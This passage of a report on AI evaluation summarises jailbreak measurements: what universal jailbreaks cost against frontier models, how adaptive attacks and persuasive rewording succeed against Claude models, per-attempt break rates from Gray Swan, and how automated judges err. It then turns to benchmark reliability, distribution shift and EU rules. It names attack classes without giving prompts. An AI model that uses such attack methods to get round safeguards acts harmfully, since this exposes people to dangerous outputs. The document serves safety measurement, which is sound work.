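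The spread in cost between models depends on the method of calculation. The $58 is an average cost per jailbreak found, and many of those jailbreaks may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate that discounts near-copies and includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. By this estimate, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where it failed, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the cheap first screening would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5. Depending on the method, the two strongest models cost at least 15 times or at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest. They stayed ahead of the other two in every variation the team tried.

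*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the leaderboard a floor, "not a clean bill of health". The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The team checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The most important caveat for the two models with no failures is that the tests left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

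### Adaptive attacks and the newest models

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recently published language-model defences with adaptive attacks that succeeded over 90% of the time, although the success rates reported from the original tests were near zero. Image defences had failed in the same way years earlier.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much adaptation raises attack success against strong commercial models. An uncensored open model, without help from human experts, attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories. The table gives the share of attempts that a panel of five automated judges confirmed as successful.

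| Attack class | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search over many versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive rewriting of one request | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Against Fable 5, adaptive search succeeded more than a hundred times as often as fixed disguises. Part of that difference arises because one "attempt" at adaptive search is a whole series of messages about one request. But adding more steps helped little. Most successes came within one or two rounds of revision, which again suggests that a minority of requests are easy to break and the rest are hard.

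These results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Breaking 5% of requests with a separate attack for each is far easier than breaking 75% of the requests in a domain with a single attack. Franco's categories also include copyright infringement and bad financial advice, which developers may guard against less heavily than weapons.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. On the two attack classes that all three faced, attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.72% of the time against its predecessor. Franco warns that these results aren't directly comparable, because the tests of Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model.

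For more recent releases, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Gray Swan is a security company that also runs public contests in which people try to break models. Its benchmarks use single-message and multi-turn attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. These are its results for three models it added in November 2026:

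| Model | Chemical, per attempt | Biological, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The repeated-attempt formula assumes that attempts are independent and all requests are equally hard. On those assumptions, ten attempts at a chemical request would break GPT-6.2 Astra 13% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 44% of the time. A hundred attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra 76% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon nearly 100% of the time. These figures are probably too high for an attacker who merely repeats attempts, because some requests are harder than others, but an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could do better.

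In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 human attackers sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, half the participants would have broken a model within 25 messages. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever broke a model. Many probably gave up early, but skill must also vary widely. The average rate therefore describes neither typical participants nor the best ones, who give developers more reason to worry.

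A model can also get a low break rate by refusing too much. One that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, introduces a Safety Index that accounts for this. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. One of its five evaluations applies common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tests open models without any added safety filters, since an attacker could run them that way. The index is an average over a fixed set of requests, so it can help someone choose a model for ordinary use, but it doesn't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds or show how the chance of a break grows with more attempts.

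These rates don't measure how much harm a jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and its ease of use, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### Errors by automated judges

Deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgment, unlike checking an image classifier's label, and studies with thousands of answers usually use another language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as an attacker's successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and those errors are independent, it will report at least one break within 100 attempts 63% of the time, even for a model that never produces a harmful answer.

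In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models and kept 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. (The paper mistakenly gives this as the percentage of harmless answers.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other automated judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

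The coin-flip result applies to difficult cases. One judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The four judges would do better on the full range of a model's answers. But an attack's reported success depends on the flagged answers, so the errors still matter. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that tries a very large number of variations from first place to last.

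One recommendation is to collect several flagged answers for each request, because a single flag is weak evidence. If 22% of flagged answers are actually harmful, one flag means a 22% chance that the model produced a harmful answer. With ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is harmful would be about 92% if the judge's errors were independent. Using several judges on the same answer helps less, because the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

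Newer judges seem more accurate, but their errors are still too large to ignore. Franco's panel, which counted a success only if four of the five judges agreed, upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that the attack software had flagged, depending on the set of tests. The share of flagged answers that individual judges called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. A study that relied on a single judge could therefore have reported success rates three times as high with one judge as with another.

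Timm and colleagues' automated judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 answers. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Scattered false positives are very unlikely to make an attack look like a universal jailbreak, which requires success on 54 of 72 different requests, or 75%. The misses are a bigger concern, especially in biology, where the judge missed a third of successes. An attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the threshold. The judge's misses may therefore partly explain why no universal biological jailbreaks were found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

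The zeros for Claude and GPT models are harder to explain as jailbreaks the judge missed. People read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreak that the judge had missed.

### Resistance to jailbreaks and capability scores

The cost of breaking the four models in FAR.AI's test differed by a factor of at least 15, though all four were their developers' flagships. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies compares models' resistance in a public attack contest with their scores on capability benchmarks. The capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies calls the capability measure flawed, and the contest predates the newest models, so the exact figure may not hold today.

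The institute had broken the safeguards of every model it tried, but the time it needed varied widely. For some models, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with ten minutes for those against other harmful content. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' effort and investment, and has seen no evidence that the models' greater intelligence was the main cause.

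Some evidence suggests that extra reasoning helps models resist attacks. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on than with it off. A newer model can still be more vulnerable, however. Grok 4.5 resisted the expert's biological attacks better than Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

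## Whether a benchmark score is evidence of reliability

Image classifiers, Go programs and language models have all scored well on ordinary tests and then failed against opponents who looked for their weaknesses. A general argument would explain why a good score never ruled this out:

1. A test score estimates average performance on the distribution from which the test came.
2. A claim that a system is reliable covers other inputs too: inputs from a new source, inputs that someone has selected, or inputs that an opponent has chosen.
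3. Without further assumptions, average performance on the test distribution sets no useful limit on performance on those other inputs.
4. So the score alone doesn't support the claim.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise may overrate benchmarks. The second is true of only some claims, and the third leaves open how often the missing assumptions hold in practice.

### Whether the score measures even the average

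A score estimates an average only if the test questions are a fair sample of some larger set, and the questions in language model benchmarks often aren't. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

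How questions are chosen can change what a score means. The AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it handles the same kinds of problem with large, awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues focused mainly on construct validity, or how far a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. About 78% of the articles defined that ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

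A model's score also depends on how much thinking time it is allowed. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a July meeting, describes an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor scored 79%, but the predecessor had used more thinking time. The difference was large when both models had equal thinking time.

### Claims that involve no attacker

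A properly sampled test is enough to support the claim that a classifier will get about 95% of similar photographs right. In most uses of AI, nobody is trying to cause errors. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability for AI agents as good behaviour under natural variation and accidental faults, and exclude attacks. Robust accuracy can be the wrong measure for claims like these, as it is when a camera has a noisy sensor but nobody is attacking it.

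How common attackers are can decide which network is better. Suppose a robust network loses C points of clean accuracy compared with an ordinary one and gains G points under attack. If a share q of inputs come from an attacker, the robust network makes fewer errors overall when

q > C/(C + G).

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary network has about 99.5% clean accuracy. If the ordinary network gets every attacked input wrong, the robust network loses 5.8 points of clean accuracy (C) and gains 73.7 points of robust accuracy (G), so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an error on a clean input, the robust network does less harm overall when more than about 0.8% of inputs are attacks.

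But inputs can be unrepresentative without an attacker. Suppose a diagnostic program is right on 99% of routine cases and 59% of difficult ones, and one case in ten is difficult. Its average accuracy is 95%, but a doctor who consults it only about difficult cases will get a wrong answer 41% of the time. The second premise therefore applies to many ordinary uses, and a developer who wants to avoid it has to say which inputs the claim covers.

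### Attackers who don't need tiny changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that the usual tests describe attackers who hardly exist. Well over fifty papers had assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to work that way and found no convincing example. They sorted attackers by what limits their inputs:

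| Limit on the attacker's input | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may notice any change | No convincing example found |
| The original content must survive | Pirating a boxing match whose viewers will put up with odd cropping |
| The input must not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| It must carry some payload | Spam or malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

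Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a classifier misread it. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

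Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench is wrong on 5.15% of CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would need about 19 images on average to find an error. The adversarially trained version is wrong on 16.17%, so the attacker would need about six.

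There is good reason not to treat robust accuracy under a small budget as a measure of security, because an attacker may be able to make larger changes. That doesn't make the clean score more reliable, since an attacker allowed larger changes can still make all the small ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested larger changes on the MNIST digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, which withstands small changes to every pixel unusually well. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, with no knowledge of the network, usually fooled it within about six attempts.

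Ian Goodfellow disagreed with the paper's other authors, who argued that a classifier that is wrong on more inputs should be easier to attack. He argued that in security the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method tries only one change to each image, a tiny fraction of the changes an attacker is allowed to make, and still fools most undefended networks.

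### How far other inputs can depart from the average

The third premise is a correct mathematical claim. If a system has an error rate of e on the test distribution, and no input is more than w times as common in use as in the test, its error rate in use is at most w × e. The doctor who consults the program only about difficult cases makes those cases ten times as common. The program's average error is 5%, so the bound is 50%, and its actual error is 41%. At w = 20 the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the error rate. An opponent who can submit the same failing input every time can make w as large as they like.

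Another classical bound limits the difference between a classifier's accuracies on two distributions to at most d, the largest difference in the probability the distributions give to any set of inputs. For images this bound is usually useless. If a program can tell with 99% accuracy which of two hospitals a tissue slide came from, given equal numbers of slides from each, d is at least 0.98. The bound then allows a classifier that is right on 95% of slides at the first hospital to be wrong on every slide at the second.

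Selection can produce nearly this result with real photographs. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by collecting labelled photographs from the web and keeping those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and, by design, none of these. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks with lower standard accuracy than the ResNet-50 also scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while more accurate networks did much better.

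### Accuracy under natural shift

In practice, standard accuracy predicts accuracy on new data far better than these bounds suggest. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that the standard score predicted accuracy well on photographs from four other sources. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) found the same with more than 3,000 trained models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to vision transformers.

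They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test against its accuracy on the shifted data, using a scale that stretches differences close to 0% and 100%. The points usually fell near a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Standard test | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
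| ImageNet | New images collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

This is the best evidence that benchmark scores are some indication of reliability. A buyer choosing between two image classifiers for a setting mildly different from the benchmark should usually take the one with the higher score.

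But a tight line doesn't mean that accuracy stays the same. All 78 ordinary networks that Taori and colleagues plotted were less accurate on the new ImageNet images than on the old ones. Researchers have to test a number of models on the shifted data to find out where the line is. The line is therefore one of the third premise's "further assumptions", and there is evidence for it only for the shifts that people have measured.

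Taori and colleagues use the line to separate robustness from accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its standard score. For example, if a network scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted data, where the line predicts 70%, its effective robustness is 5 points. Most techniques for improving robustness produced almost no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on more varied data sometimes helped, but by at most about two points among the most accurate networks on the new ImageNet images.

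Adversarial training helped with one natural change, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues scored each network on the frame it handled worst among about 20 neighbours. On one of two video collections, adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 points above the line. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the ordinary version, because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

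The linear relationship also fails to hold for some distribution shifts. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides that a new hospital had prepared and scanned differently. Networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship.

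*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several real datasets on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse after a shift. Researchers who pick models by standard accuracy on such data will pass over the ones that do best after a shift and never see the problem. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one cause. The correlation can turn negative if some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features.

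A good overall correlation can also hide groups for which it fails. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched commonly used shifted test sets and found subsets in which models with higher standard scores were less accurate. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the shifted data. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

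Searching a large test set can turn up misleading subsets by chance, so the proportions may exaggerate the problem. The X-ray result is more convincing because the patients share a medical condition that a hospital could check for separately.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how the less dependable of two text classifiers can score better on average. In the training data, a cue involving actors tended to appear with one label. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across training sets.

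| Test condition | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Average of the three | 73.4% | 70.4% |

The ordinary classifier scores three points higher on average but almost ten points lower when the cue is misleading. Anyone who controls the cue can therefore determine which of these differences applies.

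The evidence above concerns average accuracy on unaltered data. It gives no reason to trust a benchmark score as a guide to accuracy under attack, since ordinary ImageNet networks with very different scores all fall to about zero accuracy under the standard attacks.

### Attackers can fool people too

Human judgement can also fail badly in the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues mention camouflage, disguises, smoke and mirrors, and note that changes designed to fool classifiers can also fool people who have little time to look. Employers and examiners still treat exam results as evidence of competence. If exam results count as evidence that a doctor is competent, even though a clever fraud could deceive that doctor, it seems unfair to demand more from a program.

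The comparison counts against any standard that requires a system never to fail, but it doesn't show that a score means the same for a program as for a person. People who can solve a problem in one wording can nearly always solve it in another, so human exams seldom repeat a question. Language models often fail when a problem they can solve is reworded, so Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several wordings. Similarly, a superhuman Go program overlooks a threat to a ring of stones that an amateur would notice.

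We also have long experience of how people fail, and we use guards, second opinions and audits to catch those failures. Gilmer and colleagues note that the failures of learned systems may not follow historical patterns of human error, or even of software error, and that test error may not reveal them. A trick that deceives a program also works on every identical copy until somebody fixes the flaw, whereas a trick that deceives one bank clerk may not work on the next.

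### Security as a question of cost

Security engineers assume that any lock can be broken, so they compare what an attack costs with what the attacker stands to gain. Gilmer and colleagues point out that companies use malware detectors even though they expect that a determined attacker can evade them. The detectors are still worth having if evasion is expensive, or if they free experts to work on harder cases. On this view, the existence of a harmful input is weak evidence about whether a system is safe enough to use.

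This objection is right, and it is a good reason to report how difficult an attack is as well as how often it succeeds. But a benchmark score doesn't measure that difficulty either, so accepting the objection means running a different test. The MNIST classifier that usually failed within six random lines had excellent clean accuracy, and the price of a universal jailbreak differed at least 15-fold between flagship language models.

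The effort needed for an attack can also fall suddenly. At the Seoul workshop, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that its testers now rarely find a complete jailbreak for the leading closed models, but often find that every layer of protection except one fails. An attack then takes a lot of effort, but a single new technique could reduce it.

### What a run of tests without failures shows

Suppose a system passes n independent tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were p, it would pass all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

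(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 1,000 passes, the true failure rate may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million uses. One failure in 1,000 tests raises that limit to about 0.47%. A developer who fixes the failure and then passes the same 1,000 tests can't claim the 0.3% limit, because those tests are no longer a fresh sample for the repaired system.

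The limit also rises if the inputs in use differ from those in the test. If some inputs are up to ten times as common in use as in the test, the limit goes from 0.3% to 3%. If an opponent picks the inputs, there is no limit. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial high-dimensional dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the classifier was wrong less than once in 100 million inputs.

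Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues give the US aviation regulator's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by trial at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Gleave made a similar point at the Seoul workshop, arguing that serious failures are so rare that even a year of testing reveals little about them. He recommended building systems from parts that engineers can test separately, and basing the argument for the whole system's safety on those parts.

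### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A tester can learn more from the same number of questions by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows.

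For the extreme requests, the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose that among 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous (the cutoff for the worst 1%) has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous (the cutoff for the worst 0.1%) has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have an exponent of about −2.7, and the worst of 100,000 about −1.8, or a probability of 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values instead of two.

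They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and versions of them without safety training. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

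A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests, had an average error of about 250-fold. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that uses only the extremes. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any text. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the forecasts were right three times in four about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

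A forecast within a factor of ten is crude, but a developer can use it to judge whether to expect trouble in the first week or after several years. Like the 3/n limit, however, the forecast depends on the requests in use coming from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues state that they did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They also checked forecasts for at most 500,000 requests, while popular models answer billions a day.

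### What a sound report would contain

A developer who wants to claim more than an average has to report more than one. For the classifier that labelled 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, a useful report might contain the following, with invented details about its use:

- The images are a random sample of those that cameras at three named sites took in March, and the classifier is version 2.
- It labelled 95% of them correctly, with a 95% interval from 93.6% to 96.4%. At the worst site it labelled 88% correctly.
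- It never mistook a person for an empty road in 1,000 images that contained people, so that error could still occur in up to 0.3% of such images.
- Against an attacker who knows the network and can change each colour value by a stated amount, its accuracy is between 60% and 76%. The lower figure comes from certificates and the upper one from attacks designed for this network.
- Nobody has tested it at night, at other sites or against larger changes.

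The last item is the one developers have least incentive to include. It tells a buyer where the other figures stop applying.

Agents need further tests because they act over many steps. Rabanser and colleagues recommend running every task several times, rewording the instructions, renaming data fields and making tools fail at random. When they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most models handled the failures well. The newest models were also better at estimating their overall chance of success. On one of two benchmarks, however, they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, which users need to know to decide what to check.

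They also keep harmful errors out of their overall score, because an agent that acts safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average. Even when no error is catastrophic, how reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but it shouldn't work unsupervised.

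### What official texts require

NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides terms for part of such a report. It covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the kind of AI system, and the stage at which the attack happens. For systems that classify or predict, it distinguishes inputs designed to cause errors from tampering with training data and theft of private information. A developer can use it to state a threat model that others will understand, but it doesn't set a required level of robustness.

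The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing legal duties. As adopted in 2024, its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must cope with errors and faults and, where appropriate, be protected against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. Developers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the developer has tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect them.

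The Act therefore treats accuracy and robustness as separate properties, a distinction that the argument about benchmark scores supports. But Article 15 does not specify minimum figures, perturbation budgets or attack methods. A developer could test against a weak attack and report an impressive result, as the designers of many failed defences did in good faith. The requirement's effect will depend on the technical standards that fill in these details.

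These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 15. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into other products.
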